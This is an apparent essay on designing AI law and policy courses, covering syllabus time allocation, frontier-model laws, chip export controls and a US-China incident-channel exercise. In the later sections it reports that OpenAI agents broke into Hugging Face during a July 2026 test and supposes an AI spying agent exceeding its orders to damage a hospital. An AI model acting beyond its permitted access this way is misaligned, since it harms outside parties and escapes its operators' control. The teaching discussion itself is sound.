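Summaries by lawyers can also be wrong or out of date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the RAISE Act's effective date as 1 July 2027, six months later than other accounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version dropped a test based on $100 million in training costs, so a student who relies on an older summary will apply the wrong definition. The reading list should give each law's status, its effective date and the day the instructor last checked the official text.

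Voluntary commitments need similar labels. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, but the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and the deadline doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. Company safety frameworks are harder to label. They began as voluntary policies, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The company still chooses much of the content, so students have to read both the statute and the framework to know what the company must do.

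Students also memorise 10²⁶ without learning what it is for, and then assume that any model below it is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler offer a better way to study a threshold, by asking which risks a rule should counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to draw the line and what to require above it. To test more than memory, an exam could give students a threshold with no duties attached and ask them to answer the other four questions.

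## Dividing time between catastrophic risk and present harms

An instructor who spends a session on frontier-model law can't spend it on hiring discrimination or privacy. Five recent syllabi from law and policy schools give about one session in twenty to catastrophic risk and about one in six to present harms. A general course should probably give more time to present harms, because more of its graduates will work on them, but it should still keep about six of 26 sessions for frontier models and catastrophic risk.

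### What five syllabi cover

A tally like this depends heavily on its coding rule. In this one, each session gets the first code on the list that fits:

- **Catastrophic risk:** the title or description names it or one of its forms, such as extreme risks, mass-casualty weapons or existential risk, even if the session also covers other things.
- **Frontier governance:** the session is mostly about laws, tests or controls for the most capable general-purpose models.
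- **Present harms:** the session is mostly about harms such as discrimination, privacy loss, deepfakes, defamation or injury to users.
- **Jobs, competition and intellectual property:** the session is mostly about these.
- **Everything else:** this includes technology, history, military uses and general surveys of law.

If a session's title and description don't determine its code, the assigned reading does, measured in pages where the syllabus gives page numbers. If two subjects get equal weight, the session counts toward the one named first in its title. The tally leaves out exams, reviews, spare sessions, student presentations and debates with no listed topic.

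| Course | Sessions | Catastrophic risk | Frontier governance | Present harms | Jobs, competition, IP | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persily and colleagues, Stanford, 2025 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ferraro and Jaffer, George Mason, 2026 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Levine and Todd, Houston, 2026 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Reilly, Syracuse, 2026 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
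| Henderson, Princeton, 2024 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 85 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 42 |

Stanford accounts for most of the frontier material, with nine sessions in the first two columns. The other four courses have three between them, out of 65. Houston's list of state laws for autumn 2026 includes several from California but not SB 53, which took effect in January. The closest the Houston course comes to catastrophic risk is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. It is a poor introduction to the subject because students could easily conclude that the whole field is like that.

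No second coder has checked these codes, and some are debatable. Stanford's lecture on EU law counts as frontier governance only because the Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes up 55 of its 107 pages. Syracuse's *Schedule* lists only topics, so "Democracy & AI" is coded as "everything else", though the class may have been about deepfakes. Coding by session also misses single readings, such as the primer on liability for large-scale AI damage assigned in Henderson's class on tort law. But even if every frontier governance session counted as catastrophic risk, the total would be only 12 of 85, or 14%.

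A session can also give a topic less attention than its code suggests. George Mason's eighth class covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and disinformation in two hours, and mass-casualty weapons take up 18 of its 35 pages.

Stanford's two sessions on catastrophic risk are the first and last lectures. For the first, students read *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and 41 pages arguing that AI is a "normal" technology. Only the last lecture names existential risk, and only one of its 16 readings has the phrase in its title. Law students weren't expected at the last two lectures, which fell in the law school's reading period. They could also miss two others, so a law student could skip both sessions on catastrophic risk and remain eligible for the top grade. Holding the last lecture two weeks earlier would solve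 most of this problem.

Course descriptions are much less useful than session lists for seeing how a course divides its time. Harvard Kennedy School advertises an introductory course covering topics from privacy and fairness to AI systems that do their own research, but doesn't say how much time each gets. Uhl (2025), in *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a University of Chicago course built on principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency, which sounds closer to present harms. Columbia University (2026) lists "safety" among the policy challenges one course covers, which could mean anything from faulty medical software to loss of control over AI.

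### Two courses built around the question

Harvard's AI Triad course is about this dispute. Harvard Law School describes three camps: accelerationists, who think AI will greatly improve human life; safetyists, who worry about catastrophic or existential risk; and sceptics, who doubt the claims of transformation and want to focus on existing problems, such as systems that reproduce bias. Guests from each camp speak to the class, and students work out what each view assumes and depends on. Students then propose interventions that fit their own view of how AI is developing, such as laws, company policies, standards, new institutions or engineering work. The course has no exam but offers an optional paper of at least 20–25 pages.

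The design depends on who the guests are. Another Harvard Law School page about the course lists five talks in an AI governance speaker series. Two are about using tort law or litigation to make AI safer, and none of the titles is about discrimination or another present harm. The course's guests may not come from this series, but an instructor who relied on a similar one would have to invite the sceptics separately.

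Sorting views into three camps also leaves out an important position. Curl's *AI Policy and the Legal System* turns the camps into a grid based on whether AI is unprecedented and whether its effects will be good or bad.

| | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | Accelerationists | Safetyists |
| Comparable to earlier technologies | Normalists | Sceptics |

The grid is better for teaching because it asks students to answer two separate questions instead of picking a side. Accelerationists and safetyists, for instance, agree about how powerful AI will become. But many people don't fit in one box, and it is reasonable to expect both great benefits and serious danger.

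The legal scholar Kevin Frazier's course template on H2O emphasizes catastrophic risk from the start. Frazier writes that AI poses "substantial, potentially existential risks", and the course opens with the potentially catastrophic consequences of developing AI without enough law. Students then study specific threats and the legal tools for reducing them. They need no prior knowledge of AI, and the full version lasts 16 weeks.

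| Assignment | Weight |
|---|---|
| Literature review | 15% |
| Memo to an official | 30% |
| Policy pitch | 15% |
| Best two threat exercises | 25% |
| Briefing on AI safety news | 5% |
| Participation | 10% |

The first three make up a single project on one risk, which can be short-term or long-term. The most distinctive part is the threat exercises, in which students write two to four pages on what makes a threat more or less likely, who could change those factors, what each of them could do, and how to get them to do it. They must also give the legal basis for each action and the barriers to it. For loss of control, a student might propose that a state legislature require tests before release, then explain who would enforce the requirement and whether federal law might override it.

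The units are broader than the opening suggests, and much of their material would fit in a course that never mentioned extinction. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, on the same H2O platform, covers loss of control, alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and power-seeking. *Threat 2* covers disinformation and cyberattacks, and *Threat 3* covers democracy, autocracy and the international order. Open Casebook's *AI and [specific areas of law]* covers speech, administrative, international, liability and contract law.

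### The case for each emphasis

People who would put present harms first can point to victims, evidence and law. *Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age* describes Australia's Robodebt, an automated welfare debt recovery scheme that unlawfully targeted hundreds of thousands of people, and Britain's Horizon scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to false fraud accusations against thousands of sub-postmasters. Neither case involved a frontier model, which strengthens the argument by showing how much damage officials can do with ordinary software when no one questions its output.

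Such cases are also good teaching material. Students can find out who approved the system, who complained, who ignored the complaints and what finally stopped it, then compare their own advice with what happened. Many graduates of public affairs programmes will later buy or supervise systems like these. Law students can work with statutes and judgments that are already binding. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills cover topics ranging from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI.

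One argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which works badly if the harm is too large to compensate or reverse. The rules, the testing methods and the people who understand them therefore have to exist beforehand. Another argument is that governments can't count on companies to take enough care. Kolt (2024) argues that AI labs are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

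Another argument for covering catastrophic risk is that the tally shows it is neglected. Houston has six sessions on intellectual property and none on frontier models, so students would probably learn more from a first session on SB 53 than from the sixth on intellectual property. This argument is much stronger for the first few sessions on catastrophic risk than for the tenth.

The scale of a possible catastrophe also matters when dividing course time. An AI-assisted attack that kills a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year if its annual chance is one in 1,000, but one death a year if the chance is one in a million. No one can measure the chance well enough to choose between those figures. Supporters of emphasizing catastrophic risk say that students should therefore learn to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Critics answer that a guess no one can check could justify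 giving the subject almost any share of the course.

A third group would rather not divide the course by type of risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how people adopt it, not just on what the newest model can do, and that institutions, competitors and the physical world all limit how fast it can change things. They would call electricity a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. An instructor who agreed would spend more time on hospitals, schools and banks, on the regulators they already have, and on making those institutions harder to damage. Much of that work is useful even if the forecast of gradual change is wrong, but it could leave students knowing little about the few companies whose models matter most if progress turns out to be fast.

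The last option is to teach the dispute, as the Triad does. Graduates will have to work with people from every camp, and knowing what each camp assumes can help them see why a colleague rejects a proposal that seems obviously sensible. Students also learn that the experts disagree, which a course with a settled view might hide. But a term of debate can leave them knowing everyone's opinions without knowing what the law requires. In a general course, one session with a good assignment should be enough. For example, each student could write the best case for the camp they find least convincing and name one event in the next two years that would change their mind.

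### What the sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If *AI 2027* is roughly right, students who graduate in 2028 will have to deal with the most dangerous systems in their first jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower progress. If they are right, those students will have years to learn about such systems at work, and a term spent mostly on superhuman AI would have been a poor use of their time. Instructors can't settle this question, but they can avoid basing the whole course on one answer.

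The sides also disagree about whether the same institutions can deal with both kinds of risk. Curl's slides suggest that at least the same method can be applied to both. He starts with the harm, then asks which actors could be responsible for it, what tools already exist and how new law could fill the gaps. The possible actors include chip makers, cloud companies, developers, deployers and users. His six harms include bias and psychological harm as well as cyber and physical security threats, but not loss of control, so an instructor would have to add it.

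The same questions lead students to different actors and different evidence depending on the harm. For a biased hiring tool, students would probably choose the employer or the software vendor, because either can check results across thousands of applicants and correct them. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they would choose the model's developer or its cloud provider, and the check has to happen before anyone succeeds. Discrimination cases can use statistics from real decisions, while a regulator trying to prevent a mass-casualty attack has to rely mostly on tests.

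Enforcement for catastrophic risk and present harms overlaps only partly. Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's AI act, and Illinois's attorney general shares responsibility for its frontier law, but California's frontier incident reports go to an emergency services office that has little to do with biased hiring. Training in evidence and enforcement therefore serves both subjects, but students need separate sessions on what each kind of harm looks like. This supports teaching the shared methods early and dividing only the remaining sessions between the two subjects.

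### Whether a course may recruit students to a cause

Some of the argument is about whether a course for credit should try to turn students into advocates, a question that would arise in any subject. In the template, Frazier openly aims to increase the number of early-career professionals who are "interested in AI safety and eager to work in the space", and calls this field building. A critic could fairly object that students are paying for an education, and that the instructor shouldn't decide in advance what they ought to worry about.

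Frazier can fairly reply that no one has to teach the template as written. He tells instructors that they can and should change its sections, and he put it on H2O so they could publish their own versions. Some of the template's questions are also open. The first class on loss of control includes questions about why safety concerns might be overblown and why people might underrate them, and a later class includes one about whether disinformation is an existential risk at all.

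Other questions are worded as if existential risk were already established. Students have to explain how AI turns cyberattacks "into an existential risk" and how disruption to the international order poses "an existential threat". Katja Grace's counterarguments to the case for existential risk are only recommended reading, though a note in the template suggests making them required. A busy instructor adapting the course will probably keep most of the template, so the default version matters even if instructors can change any of it.

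A few edits would answer most of the criticism. The instructor could require Grace's essay and rewrite the leading questions to begin with "whether". In the threat exercise, students could also say what evidence would persuade them that the threat is minor. The main project currently requires every student to propose a way to reduce a risk, and it should also let students advise an official to reject a proposal. The instructor could still tell students about jobs in AI safety.

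The same charge applies on the other side to Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, which also aims to build a field and is further along. It reports that more than 80 universities in 35 countries use its syllabus and that its network includes 400 educators, while Frazier's template describes a mailing list that hasn't formally launched. Both are trying to get more people to work on problems they consider serious, so the useful test of a course is whether a student who disagrees can still get full marks.

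Recruitment is less of a problem outside the classroom. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025) aimed to prepare participants to begin a career in AI safety. The group's *Spring 2026 BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2026) instead aimed to provide knowledge useful for "developing a critical perspective" and for careers after Brown. The newer wording would suit a university course better, but people who join a weekly reading group with "AI Safety" in its name know what they are choosing, and the group requires no work outside its meetings.

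### The agent incidents of 2026

The division between present harms and future catastrophes was never completely clean, and it became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The break-in involved frontier models and had a real victim, but it fell far short of a catastrophe. A class session on it would count as frontier governance under the coding rule above, which shows how little the two main labels help to classify such events.

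Incidents like this weaken an argument on each side. Instructors who left out loss of control because it had no cases now have at least one, with dates, documents and a company that was harmed. Those who said that law must come before any event now have smaller failures to learn from, so they can no longer treat the subject as pure forecasting. George Mason's class already makes similar use of Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign that AI largely carried out.

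Students shouldn't conclude too much from one case. A safetyist could treat the July attack as an early warning that agents will act outside the limits people set. A sceptic could call it an ordinary security failure by a company that ran a badly contained test. A normalist might compare it to an industrial accident and ask about containment, insurance and liability. The known facts fit all three readings fairly well and are almost no help in estimating the chance of an attack that kills thousands.

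In a good exercise, students would write down what each camp would expect to find before they see the facts. They might predict whether the agents had instructions to attack an outside company, or whether ordinary access controls would have stopped them. They would then mark each prediction as right, wrong or unanswered. This commits each camp to claims that could turn out to be false, which general debates about the future rarely do.

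These incidents deserve at least one session in any AI governance course. They fit well in the middle of the term, after students have learned enough law to ask who was responsible and before the course moves to larger risks.

### One course under two allocations

Suppose a school has a 26-session course, taught twice a week for 13 weeks. Ten sessions are the same whatever the emphasis, which leaves 16 to divide. One version of the course has 12 of those on present harms and four on frontier models and catastrophic risk. A second version reverses the numbers.

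| Subject | Present harms first | Catastrophic risk first |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems work and how people test them | 3 | 3 |
| Legal and policy instruments | 4 | 4 |
| The dispute over emphasis | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination in hiring, credit and benefits | 4 | 1 |
| Wrongful government decisions | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy, deepfakes and defamation | 3 | 1 |
| Chatbots that harm their users | 2 | 1 |
| Frontier-model laws | 1 | 4 |
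| Agent incidents and loss of control | 1 | 3 |
| Biological and cyber misuse | 1 | 3 |
| Liability and international rules for very large harms | 1 | 2 |
| Exam and presentations | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |

Suppose students from both versions are asked to help a state benefits agency buy software that flags possible fraud. Students from the first version should be able to ask how many flags are wrong and whether errors fall more heavily on one group. They could draft an appeals process and a contract that lets the agency switch the software off, and they would have studied Robodebt closely enough to know which warnings officials ignored. Students from the second version would also ask about false alarms, because both groups had the same technical sessions. But after only one session on discrimination, they would probably miss some of the legal problems, and they would have had little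 practice designing an appeals process.

If a developer published its safety framework and a state official asked what was missing, students from the second version could calculate whether the statute covers the model, compare the framework with the statute and ask whether the company's tests would catch the dangers it lists. They could also draft an incident-reporting rule and find a loophole in it. Students from the first version could explain roughly what the law requires but would have trouble telling a serious test from a weak one.

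Both groups could analyse a case in which an agent breaks into another company during a test, and a legislative hearing would need both analyses. The first group would be better at finding claims that the injured company might bring under existing law, while the second would be better at saying what the developer should have done before running the test and what it should report afterwards.

For a school with only one course, the first version is the better starting point because more graduates will deal with hiring tools, benefits systems and chatbots than with frontier developers. That version still gives frontier material too little time. The easiest sessions to cut are the fourth on discrimination and the third on privacy, deepfakes and defamation. Using those two sessions for frontier-model law leaves ten sessions on present harms and six on frontier models and catastrophic risk. With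 the session on agent incidents, that is enough for the full four-session sequence on legal texts, compute, thresholds and a real incident.

The second version makes sense at a school where students can learn about present harms in other courses, such as the employment discrimination and privacy courses that many law schools teach. It also suits a school that sends graduates to AI developers, national regulators or treaty negotiations. In either case, the course description should list how many sessions each subject gets, so that students know which version they are choosing.

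## Teaching AI in security studies and international relations

Courses for future diplomats and security analysts have to cover how states use AI against each other and compete for the chips that run it. Four recent syllabi do this differently. All cover competition between great powers, but none lists a session on how one state could check that another was keeping an AI agreement. That is a serious omission now that the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI.

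### What four courses assign

Programmable Mutter's *A syllabus for the new global politics* sets out Henry Farrell's course at Johns Hopkins SAIS, apparently for autumn 2024. The course covers conflict between the United States, China and the EU over information networks, AI and semiconductors. *Markets, Models and Militaries* (Arora, 2026), a course at India's Jindal School of International Affairs, covers AI alongside biotechnology, space and other technologies. *Science, Technology, and International Affairs* (Krause, 2026), taught at Georgia Tech, has a similarly wide range but lists topics without weekly readings. Persily and colleagues' Stanford course includes a lecture on national security and international governance, though it is not taught in an international affairs school.

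| | SAIS | Jindal | Georgia Tech | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Why AI makes human judgment more important in war; US and Chinese military AI | One week, including Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons | The autonomous weapons debate | No reading on weapons in the security lecture |
| Export controls | Two weeks on semiconductors | No session on chips; one general reading on economic coercion | Chokepoints and industrial policy | 21 pages on the US diffusion rule |
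| US-China competition | Two weeks on each country, then one on clashes over AI | The White House's AI Action Plan; AI and the balance of power | Part of three or four weeks on AI | An article on "the real AI race" |
| Arms control | No reading on treaties or verification | Nuclear proliferation and the Outer Space Treaty | Two weeks on nuclear weapons, including arms control | Historical analogies, in an earlier lecture |
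| International institutions | China's role in global AI governance and technical standards | The UN's scientific panel on AI; African Union and ASEAN documents | Internet governance | The UN's AI report and two papers on international bodies |

SAIS has the best treatment of export controls. Students learn how companies make chips in the third week, then return to the subject in the twelfth, once they know how each power organises its economy. The readings stop in 2024, so anyone reusing the syllabus will have to replace some of them.

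Jindal is better on institutions, though the African Union and ASEAN documents are only recommended. Its week on military AI requires two whole books and four other works, so the instructor needs to pick chapters. Stanford's security lecture also assigns too much reading for a 90-minute class, with 137 pages, a *Foreign Affairs* article and at least the executive summary of the UN report.

Other schools approach AI through the study of war or diplomacy. King's College London offers a module on how AI could change military strategy and the organisations that wage war. Columbia University's seminar *AI & Conflict Prevention* (2026) is partly about using AI, and its students examine tools meant to predict political, economic and military trends.

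At Harvard Kennedy School, Jake Sullivan teaches a course that puts students in the position of officials choosing AI strategies. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States imposed its main chip controls on China in 2022, and Farrell assigns a speech Sullivan gave that September. Few people can explain the trade-offs of the controls better, but he has an interest in defending them, so his students also need to read critics of the policy.

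An instructor starting from scratch could use GovAI's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a long reading list for people new to AI, international relations or both. GovAI says a class version would probably have to be much shorter. Just Security's *"In Focus" Syllabus Supplements* (2026), updated in August, collects recent articles on military AI and great-power competition.

### Five standard ideas

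**The security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both end up arming. AI makes this worse because a state can use the same data centre to serve hospitals or plan air strikes, and an outsider can't tell which by looking at the building. Students should ask what evidence each side could show that would reassure the other and be hard to fake.

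Wilk (2019), in *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, compares an AI race to the Cold War and says both involve prisoner's dilemmas. Students can test that claim with invented payoffs for one state:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoffs are:

- Restrain: 4p
- Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

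Restraint is better whenever p is above two thirds, so inspections that raised a state's confidence in its rival from 50% to 80% would change its decision. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, however, racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2, which is always more than 4p, and the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint will then race unless someone can punish it. Much of the dispute about an AI race is over whether getting ahead alone is worth more than mutual restraint.

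**Deterrence** means preventing an action by threatening to punish it or make it fail. Students need to ask what action a state is trying to deter and whether it would detect that action in time. Arora assigns *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. A training run isn't as clear a trigger for retaliation as a missile launch, and students who try to write down the point at which sabotage becomes justified will probably disagree.

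**Verification** means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Inspectors could count chips, compare a data centre's power use with its owner's declarations, or repeat part of a training run to see whether it gives the same result. The question is how much cheating these checks would catch. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres, five of them break the agreement, and inspectors visit 20 at random. If a visit always exposes a violation:

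- Chance of missing all five: (180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 59%
- Chance of finding at least one: 41%

Visiting 40 sites would raise the chance to 68%. Neither number covers data centres that the country never declared, so inspectors would also need satellite images, chip sales records or informants. This calculation would go well with a 24-page RAND workshop report that Persily and colleagues assign, on building some checks into the chips themselves.

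Students can compare an AI proposal with **arms-control precedents**. They should ask which conditions made an earlier agreement work and whether those conditions hold for AI. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. AI is more like biology than chemistry in that respect.

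**A regime complex** is a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements with no single body in charge. AI already has one that includes the UN, the OECD, the EU, technical standards bodies and a series of summits. Stanford assigns a 56-page Carnegie Endowment paper on the idea. Students can take one proposal, such as a common test for dangerous models, and ask which body each country would choose to run it. A government that expects to lose a vote at the UN may prefer a standards body where its companies have more influence.

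### Where the nuclear analogy helps

Krause teaches nuclear weapons in weeks 4 and 5 so that students can refer back to the topic when they study AI, while Arora leaves it until week 14. Krause's order is better because students can use deterrence and arms control for the rest of the course, instead of first learning them just before the exam.

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons works best for physical inputs and crises. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, and only a few places can produce them, so governments can try to count them or deny them to rivals. Nuclear history also shows that enemies can agree on practical measures, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963.

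The comparison between AI models and nuclear bombs fails badly because a thief can steal a model, unlike a warhead, by copying a file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours, and the owner would still have the original. The comparison between chips and uranium still holds, because the thief would need chips to run the model on a large scale.

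The other big difference is that private companies build the leading American AI models and sell them to the public, whereas governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes. A treaty between governments would therefore have to bind firms that hadn't negotiated it. Reilly (2026) writes in *Foreign Policy* that he asks his Syracuse students whether AI companies are like defence contractors and what they owe their home countries. Middlebury's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes a course devoted to the balance of power between governments and technology companies.

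A course with time for only one precedent for AI should probably choose nuclear weapons, because so many policymakers think of them first. A longer course could follow Stanford's second lecture, which compares nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet. Students who know three cases are less likely to assume that every international AI body must resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency.

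### Chips as an instrument of foreign policy

Students should learn the supply chain before the controls, since the controls work only where few suppliers exist.

| Stage | Who dominates it | Why it gives leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | Washington can restrict sales directly |
| Design software | Mostly American companies | Chip designers everywhere depend on it |
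| Lithography machines, which print circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | It is the only maker of the most advanced type |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, in Taiwan | It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States | AI chips are much slower without it |

An American export control usually requires a company to get a licence before it sends a listed product to a given country or buyer. The foreign direct product rule extends this to some goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can restrict what a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. The rule has limits, so diplomacy matters too. Farrell assigns a paper on the deal in which the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of some of their own equipment.

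The controls need a definition of an advanced chip. The main measure is total processing performance, roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The basic threshold is 4,800. Using Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit operations:

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the threshold. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold. But the H20 has fast memory, which makes it more useful for running trained models than its score suggests. Students who have already studied compute thresholds in domestic law should recognise this weakness in the threshold.

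The rules change so quickly that the changes are worth teaching as a subject:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts fast chips with fast connections between them; Nvidia responds with slower-connecting versions |
| October 2023 | The US drops the connection test, which catches those versions; Nvidia develops the H20 |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule extends controls to most of the world |
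| April–May 2025 | The US starts requiring licences for the H20, then announces the diffusion rule's withdrawal |
| August 2025 | The US allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins case-by-case review of H200 exports to China, with conditions on volume and testing |

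The diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could get chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, were almost entirely shut out. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to start complying. Stanford's autumn 2025 syllabus nevertheless required the 21-page explanation of the rule and made the one-page notice of its withdrawal optional. The two documents should be on the same list, because a student who did only the required reading could easily have thought the rule was still in force.

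Permission to sell a chip does not guarantee sales, as the H200 shows. In August 2026, seven months after the Commerce Department's change, Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales to China in its revenue forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Beijing can also discourage purchases, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. An instructor should check both governments' positions in the week of the class.

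People still disagree about whether chip controls work. Supporters say fewer chips mean fewer powerful models and fewer copies running at once, even if some chips get through. Critics say controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry, after which Washington loses its leverage. Smuggling could weaken the policy further, but no one knows by how much. *Chips on the Move* (Griffith, 2026) calls the evidence in this debate "surprisingly thin". Students should have to say how many smuggled chips would change their minds, and where they could find a reliable count.

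The LBJ School's *Supercomputers, Bombs, and Geopolitics* describes a University of Texas course that examines the successes and failures of CoCom, through which Western allies denied technology to the Soviet bloc, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Most of CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet Union. Today's chip suppliers earn a lot of money in China, so joining a new CoCom would cost them far more.

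Future compliance staff need more practice with licences and less history. *Intersection of International Business and National Security*, at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, combines export controls with sanctions, foreign investment and supply chains. Krause (2026) also teaches chips and export controls as policy instruments in *International Affairs and Technology Policy Making*. He assesses students mainly on professional writing, which would suit this material better than an exam.

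### Drafting the US-China incident channel

After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Students should notice that the two sides described the talks differently before drafting anything.

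The exercise fits in one 90-minute class. Half the students represent one country and half the other. They spend 20 minutes writing their own terms, 30 negotiating, 20 testing the result against cases and 20 discussing it. The refusals below are guesses about what each government would protect, and students should challenge them.

| Term | Opening proposal | The US would refuse | China would refuse | Possible compromise |
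|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to notify | Every serious AI incident | To report failures inside American companies that don't affect China | To report failures in military laboratories | An AI system outside its operator's control that has reached, or probably will reach, computers in the other country |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the incident | A deadline that runs before companies have told the government | A deadline that leaves no time for senior approval | A short first notice 24 hours after the national government has good reason to believe it happened |
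| Contents | A full technical report | To hand over model weights or unfixed security flaws | To name laboratories or staff | The time, the computers affected, whether the activity is continuing and how to block it |
| Follow-up | A joint investigation | To let Chinese officials into American laboratories | To let American inspectors into China | Written answers within 72 hours |

The best test is to imagine that OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shanghai in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents were probably responsible. Even if it had then told Washington at once, the compromise would have allowed the notice to reach Beijing a day later, ten days after the attack began. In the meantime, Chinese officials might have concluded that the American government was attacking them.

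Washington might not have known even then, because California's incident reports go to a state office and can take 15 days. So the American team has to add a domestic rule requiring companies to tell the federal government quickly. Students often draft international duties without asking who would supply the information.

A right to ask would help more than a shorter deadline, which wouldn't solve the problem because no one can report an attack before discovering its source. A country that is under attack and suspects an AI system from the other side could ask through the channel and get an answer within six hours, even if the answer is "we don't know yet". The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a related duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war.

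The second case should involve a deliberate operation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for cyber-espionage. Neither government would promise to report its own spying, so the draft has to exclude deliberate operations. That leaves a gap, because an AI agent on a spying mission could exceed its orders and damage a hospital. The teams have to decide whether the spying exception still applies, and a good answer will probably put the duty to warn about danger to life above it.

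Students should also specify who answers the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A monthly test message and a named duty officer on each side would require few resources. They can't guarantee that anyone will answer, but they would show early on whether the channel was working.

### Whether these courses teach a race

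Critics say that such courses teach AI as a contest with one winner and pay little attention to cooperation or to countries outside it. Some course descriptions support this criticism. King's College London says its short online course, *Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, will explain how states "compete for dominance in the AI arms race". Farrell's syllabus gives two weeks each to the United States, China and the EU but none to India, Africa or the Gulf. In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned against zero-sum thinking about AI, but Stanford lists the article as supplementary.

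The criticism doesn't fit every course. Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *From AI to Immigration, New Courses and Task Forces Tackle Issues Shaping* (2026) announces a course that looks for policies that could align European, Chinese and American approaches to technology that has both civilian and military uses. Northwestern University's *Artificial Intelligence & World Politics* (2026) describes a course on diplomacy and global governance. Stanford devotes a full lecture to China, India, Africa and Southeast Asia, while Sullivan's course includes the Gulf states and Latin America.

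Those who put competition at the centre reply that it exists whether or not instructors like it. The United States restricts chip exports to China, China subsidises its own chip industry, and a graduate who joins a foreign ministry will have to deal with both policies. They also argue that cooperation depends on understanding rivalry, because a student who doesn't know why China distrusts American inspectors is likely to draft an agreement that China won't sign.

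They are right, but that is only a reason to teach competition thoroughly. It doesn't settle whether "race" is the right word. Farrell handles this well by making students ask what an arms race is, whether one exists over AI and, if so, what kind. An instructor could also ask what would count as winning. If the answer is a lasting military advantage, the benefit of getting ahead alone is large and restraint is hard to secure, but there may be much less to win if rivals can catch up in six months.

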